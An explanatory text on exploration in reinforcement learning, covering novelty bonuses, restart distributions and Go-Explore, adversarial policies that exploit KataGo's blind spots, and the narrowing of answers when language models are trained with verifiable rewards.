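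Bonuses that shrink faster make this worse. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no method whose bonus is at most β/N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, whatever the value of β. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that it is unclear how fast the RND bonus falls, because that depends on how the predictor learns. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) adds that the bonus can vanish once the predictor generalises well enough, and that RND needs a suitable random target network.

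*Flipping Coins* proposes a bonus that is easier to interpret. Each visit to a state is paired with a random +1 or −1, and a network learns to predict it. The best prediction after N visits is the average of N coin flips, whose expected square is 1/N, so the size of the prediction can be used to estimate N.

Bonuses can also change which policy is best. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that an extra reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged. Without discounting, a learner that returns to where it started gains nothing from such a reward, because the terms cancel. Common novelty bonuses don't have this form, so they may make a different policy best. Burda and colleagues saw a sign of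 this in their RND learner. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience.

RND also gave too little incentive for long plans. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each door uses up a key. To finish the level, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors, which means leaving two easier doors closed and giving up the points for opening them. Burda and colleagues' learner rarely found this strategy.

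### When simple noise is enough

Early papers on bonuses often also changed the learning algorithm and training time, so their scores were hard to compare. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested each bonus on the same agent, an improved DQN called Rainbow, and trained it for 200 million frames per game. On Montezuma's Revenge, epsilon-greedy exploration did poorly, while the bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points. The 2016 pseudo-count method reached about 5,000 and matched the newer methods.

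On the other hard games in the comparison, epsilon-greedy did about as well as the bonuses, and on Gravitar it clearly beat some of them. On easier games, pseudo-counts usually lowered scores, while RND and curiosity only matched epsilon-greedy. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that better learning algorithms, not better exploration, may explain much of the earlier progress. Their test was less favourable to RND than Burda and colleagues' original test, because it left out some of the other techniques used there and ran for about a tenth as many frames.

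Mahankali and colleagues found a similar pattern with PPO on 57 Atari games. RND and noise in the network's weights each had a less than even chance of beating plain PPO on a randomly chosen game. Their own random-goal method failed on Montezuma's Revenge, where a novelty bonus still helped.

Malegaonkar and colleagues examined which features of a task make a bonus useful. In one task, a learner must find an invisible path across a grid. Each wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same throughout the episode, so it can succeed by remembering its mistakes. They tested two bonuses. E3B rewards observations unlike those earlier in the same episode. NovelD rewards moves from a familiar observation to a less familiar one, but only the first time the less familiar one appears in an episode. The table gives success rates for a network called RetNet, averaged over ten runs.

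| Reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for success | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| Also −1/128 point for each wrong step | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| Also 0.1 point for each step of progress | 75% | 61% | 78% |
| Also a tiny reward for re-entering known squares | 7% | 55% | 53% |

The penalty for wrong steps made learners stop collecting the data they needed. A learner loses half a point in an episode with 64 wrong steps, so if it succeeds in less than half of such episodes, it earns more by staying still. It then gets no more practice at finding the path. All the networks ended up with a success rate of zero, although the penalty doesn't change the best policy. Adding either bonus got RetNet moving again. When the reward already guided the learner along the path, E3B hindered learning and NovelD made little difference.

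A bonus also helped only if the network could use what the learner found. When the learner was rewarded only for success, E3B raised the success rate of a GRU, an older type of memory network, from 14 to 18 per cent. The success rate of a network without memory fell from 6 per cent to almost zero. In another task, the learner had to repeat a sequence of symbols that it was shown regardless of its actions, and no bonus changed the success rate by more than 8 percentage points.

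These results suggest using simple noise when rewards already guide the learner towards what it needs to learn, or when its actions don't affect the information it receives. A bonus is most useful when the learner has to seek information that earns no immediate reward.

### Choosing where episodes start

If the environment allows it, a learner can practise in a rare state by starting there. The simplest version, which textbooks call *exploring starts*, begins each episode with a randomly chosen state and first action. This would soon correct the delivery robot's predictions. One trip that started in the park and took the footbridge would raise the prediction for the bridge from 4 to 7.5. A later trip that started at the depot and took the park route would continue over the bridge and raise the prediction for the park from 3.5 to 6.75, which is more than the street is worth.

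Kakade and Langford analysed a general version, in which episodes begin in states drawn from a chosen *restart distribution* μ. This is often possible in a simulator, but not for a learner that can only follow one continuous stream of experience. On the two-state plateau, the learner almost stopped visiting the better state. With a discount factor of 0.9, starting half of all episodes in that state would keep its discounted share of visits at 5 per cent or more.

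Their algorithm, *conservative policy iteration*, also limits how far each update changes the policy. It finds a policy π′ that mostly takes better actions than the current policy π, and mixes the two:

π_new = (1 − α) π + α π′

At each step, the learner therefore follows π′ with probability α and π otherwise. Let A be the average advantage of the actions π′ takes, over the states that π visits when episodes start from μ. Let ε be the largest average advantage or disadvantage of π′ in any single state. The policy's value J_μ, scaled to an average reward per step, then changes by at least

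α/(1 − γ) × [A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))]

For small α, the gain is proportional to α but the possible loss is proportional to α², because the learner must follow π′ twice to incur the loss, first to reach a state where π′ does badly and then again in that state. Suppose γ is 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, A is 0.1 and ε is 1. Switching completely to π′ then has no useful guarantee, but setting α to 0.0025 guarantees that the value rises by at least 0.00125.

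The algorithm stops when it can't find a policy with a large enough advantage. The number of updates before this happens has a limit that depends on neither the number of states nor μ. But the quality of the final policy does depend on μ. If no policy has an average advantage above δ, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most

δ/(1 − γ)² × max_s [d*(s)/μ(s)]

where d* is again the best policy's visitation distribution and the last factor is the distribution mismatch coefficient. With γ at 0.9 and δ at 0.001, starting half the episodes in each of two states limits the shortfall to 0.2. If only one episode in 1,000 began in the state where the best policy spends all its time, the limit would be 100, which says nothing when rewards are at most 1.

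With a wide restart distribution, the algorithm improves average performance from the chosen starting states, but performance from the real starting state can get worse along the way. If the policy has too few parameters to do well everywhere, the one with the best average may also perform poorly from the real starting state. Kakade and Langford suggest including some episodes from the real start and using any prior knowledge of which states a good policy visits.

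### Policy covers

A learner can build its own restart distribution if nobody knows which states matter or can place the learner in them. *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) does this with a *policy cover*, a collection of all the policies learned so far. To start a training episode, the learner picks one of these policies, follows it for a random number of steps and trains its new policy from there. It receives a bonus for actions that the cover rarely takes. Once the new policy is trained, the learner adds it to the cover and repeats the process.

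This method keeps regions in the training data after their bonus has faded. If one of 20 stored policies goes into a side passage, one episode in 20 still starts somewhere along that policy's route, even if the current policy never goes there. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, both when the states are listed in a table and when rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

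The method was tested on a task with two combination locks. The learner's first action determines which lock it enters. At each stage, one action in ten leads to the next stage with a small penalty, and the other nine make any later reward impossible. One lock gives a reward of 5 at the end and the other gives 2, so the learner has to reach the end of both to know which is better. A learner that acts at random reaches the end of a 15-stage lock about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

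Over 20 runs each, plain PPO solved the task only when the locks had two stages. PPO with RND succeeded in 40 to 55 per cent of runs on locks with five, ten and fifteen stages. It usually reached the end of one lock, but its policy soon became almost deterministic and it never went back to explore the other. PC-PG found the better reward in every run. The network received a description of the lock and stage instead of an image, which made the states easier to tell apart than in an Atari game.

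### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, attribute many exploration failures to *detachment*, where the learner loses track of a promising region, and *derailment*, where its own exploration stops it from getting back there. For example, if 5 per cent of its actions are random, it has only a 0.6 per cent chance of repeating a 100-step route without a random action.

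*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a method of the same name that keeps an archive of the places it has found and the routes to them. It shrinks the screen images and groups those that then look alike into *cells*. It repeatedly chooses a stored cell, returns to it without random exploration, and then explores from there. It adds any new cells to the archive, along with better routes to old ones. In the Atari experiments, it returned by restoring a saved simulator state and explored by taking random actions.

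The first phase produces sequences of actions, which may fail if the game behaves slightly differently. A second phase therefore trains a policy on the best sequences while the game randomly repeats some actions. This phase also chooses where episodes start, beginning near the end of a successful sequence and moving the start backwards as the learner improves.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the resulting policies averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method under the same rules. When the cells were based on the player's room, position, level and keys instead of shrunken images, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. On Pitfall!, where earlier methods had scored nothing under these rules, Go-Explore averaged 6,954 with cells based on shrunken images and 102,571 with cells based on the player's room and position.

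Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore more closely with novelty bonuses using a simulated robot arm. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only if it succeeded. A learner with a count bonus used the same cells as Go-Explore and trained for 50 times as many frames, but it never found a reward. Go-Explore quickly found ways to put the object on each of the four shelves, and policies trained on these solutions succeeded in 99 per cent of trials. However, Go-Explore could restore the simulator to any earlier state, which isn't possible with a real robot. Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a version that instead learns a policy for returning to a chosen cell.

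### Reaching, practising and generalising

A method that reaches a rare state doesn't necessarily keep training the policy there.

| Method | Does it reach new states? | Does it keep giving them weight in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus | Yes, if nearby novelty leads there | Only while the bonus or the reward attracts the learner |
| Restart distribution | No, someone has to supply the states | Yes, in the chosen proportions |
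| Policy cover | Yes, through its bonus | Yes, while the old policies stay in the cover |
| Go-Explore | Yes | Only along the stored routes, in the second phase |

Even combined, novelty bonuses and chosen starting states don't ensure that a learner will do well in states it has never seen. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cross-shaped grid whose goal is in the centre. In training, the learner starts at the end of one of the four arms, and each starting position has its own background colour. A learner that always heads straight for the goal sees each colour with only one correct move, so it could learn to choose its move by colour, which works until the background changes. If it also practises from the other arms on each background, colour no longer predicts the correct move.

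The extra practice also needs accurate training targets. Weltevrede and colleagues trained a DQN to find a goal in four-room grids, then tested it on new layouts. Adding random moves to its replay buffer improved its test results slightly but made its value predictions less accurate, because the targets for unfamiliar states can depend on actions the learner has never tried.

Their method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration and then trains the learner from wherever it ends up. The learner gets varied starting states and experience of what its own policy does next. In the four-room test, Explore-Go kept value errors low and improved performance on new layouts more than the random moves did. It also helped several other learning algorithms, mostly on tasks where the aim is to reach a particular state. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments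 don't fully separate the benefit of wider coverage from that of more accurate values.

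## Blind spots of Go programs trained by self-play

A program can play Go better than any human and still misjudge positions that its own games seldom produce. The best-studied example is the freely available program KataGo. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Yet researchers have trained opponents that lose to amateurs but beat strong versions of KataGo in most games.

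In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo trains

KataGo starts from random play and learns only from games against itself, as its creator explains in Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Its neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and a prediction of who will win. A tree search then uses both. Each search step follows a promising line of moves until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. At every position along the way, the search picks the move with the highest value of

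V + 1.1 · P · √N / (1 + n)

where V is the average prediction for the positions already reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of earlier steps through it, and N is the number through all moves from that position. The second term is a bonus for little-tested moves, like the one in an upper-confidence rule, except that it shrinks with the network's own opinion of the move.

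Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. KataGo uses this search to play both sides of each game. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the share of search steps each move received, and its prediction of the winner is closer to the actual result. The improved network guides the search in the next games. In the main run that Wu describes, this loop produced 4.2 million games in 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors (GPUs).

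KataGo also explores by mixing random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each full search and giving every move it tries a minimum number of search steps. On the full-size board, it draws the first moves of each game, about 14 on average, at random from its own policy, and it examines an alternative move in 2.5 per cent of positions. But most of these variations stay close to games the network would play anyway, so positions that players reach only through dozens of unusual moves remain very rare.

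### A problem from 1713

By 2019, Wu knew that Go programs were weak at unusual shapes and at fights spread across the board. He tested whether different starting positions could fix this for problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider the problem the hardest ever composed in Go, and some early choices in it have effects a hundred moves later. As far as Wu knew, every earlier program had almost completely failed at it. He reported the results on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked.

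Wu took the strongest KataGo network of the time and trained it for another week on 28 GPUs. About 70 per cent of the self-play games were devoted to the problem, and the rest were ordinary games, included to preserve the program's general skill. A sixth of the games on the problem started from its initial position, and the others started partway through variations drawn from human solutions and from lines that KataGo had preferred early in the week. This was a restart distribution of the kind described earlier, and it gave the program positions but no information about which moves were good.

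During the week, KataGo kept rediscovering known human variations and changing which one it favored. It found one of the strangest moves in the accepted solution only in the last few days. By the end, it had confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found and proposed three new moves. The best known human line had Black winning by 3 points, whereas KataGo's new moves seemed to let White win by 1 or 2. Early human analysis supported the new moves but was not conclusive. KataGo still misjudged some lines badly, and in others it needed tens of thousands of search steps to settle on the right move.

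Wu didn't change the network's design, so the program must have lacked relevant experience more than the capacity to use it. However, the experiment was informal and had no comparison run. Many of the starting positions came from human solutions, and Wu left open whether KataGo would have explored enough if every game had begun from the initial position. The training also covered only one problem, and someone would have to find each blind spot before a program could be trained on it in this way.

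### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) automated the search for blind spots by training a second program, the *adversary*, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began with random parameters and would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent, so it first played early versions of KataGo, then later ones that searched more.

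The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. This worked mainly when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked it with a rule against premature passing and trained a new adversary, using about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training. The new adversary found a more serious weakness.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the group inside first, but it doesn't detect the danger. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

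The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. When KataGo used a million steps per move, the adversary won 82 per cent of 50 games, and at ten million it won 72 per cent of another 50. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

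The adversary itself plays Go badly. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes this test as imperfect because the adversary's search assumed that its human opponent would move like KataGo. People can also use the adversary's strategy against KataGo. Another member of the team, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

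Self-play could leave this error in place for two reasons. One is that rare positions have little weight in training. A prediction that gives the eventual loser a 99 per cent chance of winning has a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, under the usual loss function. If one position in 100,000 were like this, such errors would add only about 0.00005 to the average loss, so learning to avoid them would barely reduce it.

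The other reason is that KataGo's opponent in self-play has the same blind spot. If a vulnerable ring appears and the network evaluates it as safe, the opponent may never try to capture it, because it relies on the same network. The ring then survives, which confirms the network's prediction. The adversary produces results that contradict the prediction because it learns how KataGo actually plays in such positions.

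### Adding the missing positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with these rings. The original adversary won steadily less often, and it lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only 32 search steps. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against that version, it won 47 per cent of games with KataGo using 4,096 steps, still relying on rings in a slightly different form.

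KataGo's developers kept adding positions until such games made up a few tenths of a per cent of the total. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the later versions and two other defences. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained or retrained for each opponent.

| Opponent | Adversary wins, 4,096 steps | Adversary wins, 65,536 steps |
|---|---|---|
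| KataGo, 2022, no added positions | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023, 5 months of added positions | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023, 1 year | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against new adversaries | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer program, no added positions | – | 78% |

The adversaries differed in how they trained and for how long, so the rise from 47 to 75 per cent doesn't show that KataGo got worse. The one that won 75 per cent of games built larger, oblong rings. Training it and the adversaries it developed from took 9 per cent as much computing as training its opponent.

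In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. They played 18 per cent of the training games against an adversary, giving attacks far more weight than KataGo's developers had. The final version reliably beat every adversary it had trained against, as long as it could search a little. It still lost to the next adversary, and to another that had never played the intermediate versions. The defence also seems to have somewhat weakened KataGo's ordinary play, because the undefended 2022 network won 66 per cent of games against the final version.

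Most of the successful attacks still used rings. One instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions stopped KataGo from capturing back. This attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version with 512 steps of search, but it was considerably weaker when KataGo searched more.

Adding positions to the training data fixed most of the known cases but did not remove the weakness. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But fights around a ring of stones vary in the size of the ring, the liberties of each group, and the number of groups involved, among other things. There are too many combinations to supply examples of them all, and some still fool the network. Human players,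 by contrast, often grasp the idea after a few examples, Wu says.

### Data, network design and search

A shortage of data explains why the blind spot exists better than why it is so hard to remove. Small additions to the training data quickly changed how KataGo evaluated familiar rings, so its network can represent the right answers for them. But the network still failed on new variants after nine rounds of attacks had supplied many examples. Tseng and colleagues observe that these variants look almost alike to people, but that what the network learns from one doesn't carry over smoothly to the next.

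Network design could be the cause of that. KataGo's networks in these tests were convolutional, meaning that most of their layers combine information only from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. For example, the network might count liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. In a ring, the totals could travel all the way round, causing the network to count the same liberties again.

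Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution causes the weakness by training a program with a *vision transformer*, whose layers can relate any two points on the board directly. The program learned entirely from its own games and, by their estimate, reached the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 steps per move, but it had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 steps per move, and a retrained adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 steps. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

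A network's architecture still affects how well it generalises to rings, even when the training data is the same. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on the same million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional and the other also had three transformer layers. Each then played 720 games against the original adversary, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70 per cent against the convolutional network but only 24 per cent against the mixed one.

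Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's early defences also looked strong until someone retrained an adversary against them. Their experiment does suggest that a network can acquire the blind spot without self-play, since the convolutional network had learned from human games and was still vulnerable. Any data with few such fights may produce it. Self-play also helps the gap persist, because more games of the same kind don't fill it. KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that the new networks misread complicated fights less often, but that isn't a test against an adversary trained to beat them.

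More search helps with some weaknesses more than others. One adversary trained against the nine-round version won 81 per cent of games when that version used 512 steps of search, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. Raising the original KataGo's search from 4,096 steps to ten million lowered its adversary's win rate by only 25 percentage points.

This limit follows partly from how the search chooses moves. Further down the tree, it scores an untried move as somewhat worse than average, and the bonus must make up the difference. With Wu's published settings, and if the moves tried so far look about equally good, a move to which the network gives a probability of 1 per cent is first tried after about 500 steps through that position, and a move at 0.1 per cent after about 35,000. Even when the search follows the right line, it relies on the network to evaluate the position at the end of that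 line, so it may not detect the problem until it gets close to the capture. In training, KataGo used at most 1,000 steps per move, and the network can learn from the search only what the search finds.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, but they didn't test another training method at KataGo's level. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might discover attacks such as the ring and learn to resist them. Finding attacks with less computing would also help, because in the nine-round experiment it took 18 times as much computing to find them as to train KataGo to withstand them.

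## Narrowing in language models trained on their own answers

KataGo's search keeps testing moves that its network rates poorly. A language model being trained to solve mathematics or programming problems usually has no such search and learns only from the answers it happens to sample.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), an automatic checker scores the model's answers, for example by comparing the final number with a known solution or by running a program against tests. Training on these scores usually makes the model much more likely to be right on its first attempt, but it can also make its answers less varied. The trained model may then fail on problems that the original model, called the *base model*, solves at least once in a few hundred attempts.

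### One training step

Most systems use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) or a variant of it. One step goes as follows:

1. The model samples a group of answers to the same problem, often eight or sixteen.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the answer's advantage.
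4. The update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. A limit on the size of each change keeps the new policy close to the old one.

If two answers out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO uses the group average in place of a value function, so it doesn't need to train a second network to predict rewards. But every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including tokens in any mistakes the model made before it found the solution.

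### Groups without a signal

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem with probability p produces a mixed group of G answers with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of answering a problem correctly, about 92 in 100 groups of eight answers contain no correct answer and so give no training signal. A group would need 69 answers to have an even chance of containing a correct one. When the model's chance of success is 50 per cent, more than 99 per cent of groups of eight contain both correct and incorrect answers. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* that the problems that matter most for extending a model's abilities often produce no signal.

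A hard problem resembles the starved states described earlier, except that the model keeps visiting it because it remains in the training set. The model almost never produces the answer it needs to learn from, but its chance of doing so can still change because training on other problems alters the same parameters.

### Correct answers that the group misses

A mixed group can also lower the probability of a correct answer that it doesn't contain. Suppose a problem has two correct types of solution, and the model uses the rarer one 2 per cent of the time. A group of 16 answers has about a 72 per cent chance (0.98¹⁶) of not including the rarer type.

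To see what happens next, treat each type of answer as a single action of a softmax policy. A is the common correct answer, B the rare correct one and C a wrong one. If the group contains A and C but not B, the advantages of all its answers add up to zero. The update therefore raises A's score by some amount δ, lowers C's by the same amount and leaves B's where it was. But the three probabilities must still add up to 1, so for small δ, B's probability changes by about

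−δ · p_B · (p_A − p_C)

B loses probability whenever A is already more likely than C. The table shows the effect of one large update, with δ = 0.5, from two starting points.

| Answer | Strong model, before | Strong model, after | Weak model, before | Weak model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, common and correct | 60% | 79.8% | 20% | 40.1% |
| B, rare and correct | 2% | 1.6% | 2% | 2.4% |
| C, wrong | 38% | 18.6% | 78% | 57.5% |

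In the strong model, the total probability of a correct answer rises from 62 to 81 per cent while the probability of B falls. That fall doesn't matter on this problem, but it does if B's method would solve another problem on which A's fails.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive a general version of this result for any number of answers. Their slightly different update rule also lowers the score of an answer the group missed, so B would start to lose at a p_A of about 0.46 instead of 0.49. They also calculate how often a group contains both right and wrong answers but misses a given rare solution. If the model is right half the time and B has a probability of 2 per cent, this happens in 48 per cent of groups of two, 84 per cent of groups of eight and 27 per cent of groups of 64. The rate is highest for the middle size because very small groups often give no signal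 and very large ones usually include B.

Larger groups don't protect B completely. Even the exact policy gradient, which averages over every possible answer, lowers B's probability in the strong model. A is thirty times as likely as B, so A's score rises thirty times as fast.

### When falling entropy is a warning

Repeated updates of this kind make a policy less random. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, cite an approximation for how one update with step size η changes the entropy H of a softmax policy:

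ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p_a, p_a A_a)

Here p_a is the probability of action a and A_a is its advantage. When the more likely actions also tend to have higher advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If a model gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and one wrong answer otherwise, its entropy is 0.33, and training lowers it towards zero. If the model gives the right answer only 10 per cent of the time, its entropy is the same, but training first raises it to 0.69, when the two answers are equally likely, and then lowers it.

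*Entropy collapse* means that a policy loses its randomness too early and then samples few alternatives, although better ones remain to be found. Falling entropy alone doesn't show collapse, because a model should become less random as it learns the right answer. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) diagnose collapse when entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising. They train research agents that may use search engines and other tools 75 times or more in one task. In such long tasks, an early choice can determine which sources the agent sees. Their rule can wrongly indicate collapse, since the reward also levels off when a model has learned all it can.

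Entropy also doesn't depend on which answers are correct. Suppose a model uses each of two correct methods 45 per cent of the time and makes one particular mistake the other 10 per cent, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. Swapping the probabilities of the mistake and one of the methods would reduce its accuracy to 55 per cent but leave its entropy unchanged. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore distinguishes losing errors from losing different wordings of the same solution and from losing different correct strategies. It reserves "harmful collapse" for a narrowing of correct strategies that coincides with worse results over many attempts or on unfamiliar problems.

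### One attempt against many

The usual test for this narrowing is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sampled answer to a problem is correct with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5 per cent of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5 per cent and its pass@256 is almost 100 per cent. After training, it solves six of the problems in 90 per cent of attempts and the other four once in 10,000 attempts. Its pass@1 has risen to 54 per cent, but its pass@256 has fallen to 61 per cent.

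Plyusov and colleagues measured both for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, after training with different group sizes. The figures are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
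| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Pass@1 more than tripled in every case. Pass@256 was lowest with medium-sized groups, as their calculation suggests, and with groups of two it ended above the base model's. The calculation doesn't predict which group size gives the minimum in a real model. Losing alternative solutions also can't be the only cause of the drop in pass@k, because pass@k dropped during training on mazes with only one correct route each. The model must have become worse at some of those mazes while it improved at others.

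Some other measurements also suggest narrowing. Ba and colleagues trained three models on easy school mathematics and compared them with their base models in 18 tests. In 15 of them, the GRPO model did worse at both pass@16 and pass@32. But the results in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) vary between problem sets. GRPO lowered one model's pass@32 from 43 to 33 per cent on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but raised it from 23 to 33 per cent on the 2026 problems. Each set has only 30 problems, so each change amounts to three problems.

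### How narrowing spreads to unsolved problems

GRPO gives no direct signal on a problem the model has never solved. If problems didn't affect each other, the model would therefore keep answering such a problem as the base model does, and training could only help. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) tested this by treating training as a way of sampling answers. A model that draws 16 answers per problem in each pass through the training set has drawn 160 per problem after ten passes, and the paper compared these with 160 answers from the base model.

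At first, the model being trained solved new problems faster than the base model. Later it fell behind, and by the end it had solved fewer of the training problems than the base model had in the same number of attempts. It had also tried fewer different final answers, even on problems it had never solved. As the model concentrated on a few answers to the problems it had solved, its answers to the unsolved ones became less varied too. The same thing happens in ray interference, where progress on one task suppresses progress on another because the two share parameters.

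This makes the loss harder to detect and repair. Average reward keeps rising during training, while the model becomes less and less likely to get a first success on the problems it could still learn from.

### Does training add abilities?

A fall in pass@k has led many researchers to conclude that RLVR only *sharpens* a model, making it choose more reliably among solutions that the base model could already produce. Others hold that it also teaches the model to solve new problems. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts training as expanding a model's capability only if the model now solves a problem that the base model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. It counts solving a problem more reliably as a gain in efficiency.

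By that definition, expansion is almost impossible, because a softmax gives every sequence of tokens some probability. Unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens, a base model would eventually write any solution by chance. In practice, researchers ask what a model can do in a few hundred attempts.

The case for sharpening rests partly on evidence that training changes few of a model's token choices. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four trained models with their base models, token by token. The trained and base models ranked different tokens first at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions, mostly where the base model's probabilities were spread over several tokens. The trained model's top token was nearly always among the base model's top five. When the researchers replaced the base model's token with the trained model's at every such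 position, the base model's accuracy rose to exactly that of the trained model. This was practically guaranteed, because both models always chose their most probable token, so the replacements reproduced the trained model's answer.

Their stronger evidence comes from a method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. It collects a few hundred answers from the base model and trains only on the positions where the model is uncertain, making tokens that led to right answers more likely. It matched or beat publicly available RLVR models after minutes of training on a single GPU. If a fixed set of the base model's own answers is enough, those RLVR models probably gained little from exploring. However, the method uses only problems that the base model sometimes solves, so it can't show what training does for the others. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changes a model's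 final outputs but not how the model internally represents errors in arithmetic.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested sharpening directly. They sampled whole answers from a base model in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which favours answers that were already likely. On 500 fairly easy mathematics problems, this improved results by a few percentage points, far less than RLVR did. On harder AIME problems, it gave no consistent gain. The sampler also left more answers unfinished at the length limit, so a better sampler might help more.

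They then let the base model write most of each answer, but used the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions, or some 250 tokens per answer. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent. With 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 for the trained model alone. Much of the benefit of training is therefore compatible with more varied answers, although this method has to run both models at every token.

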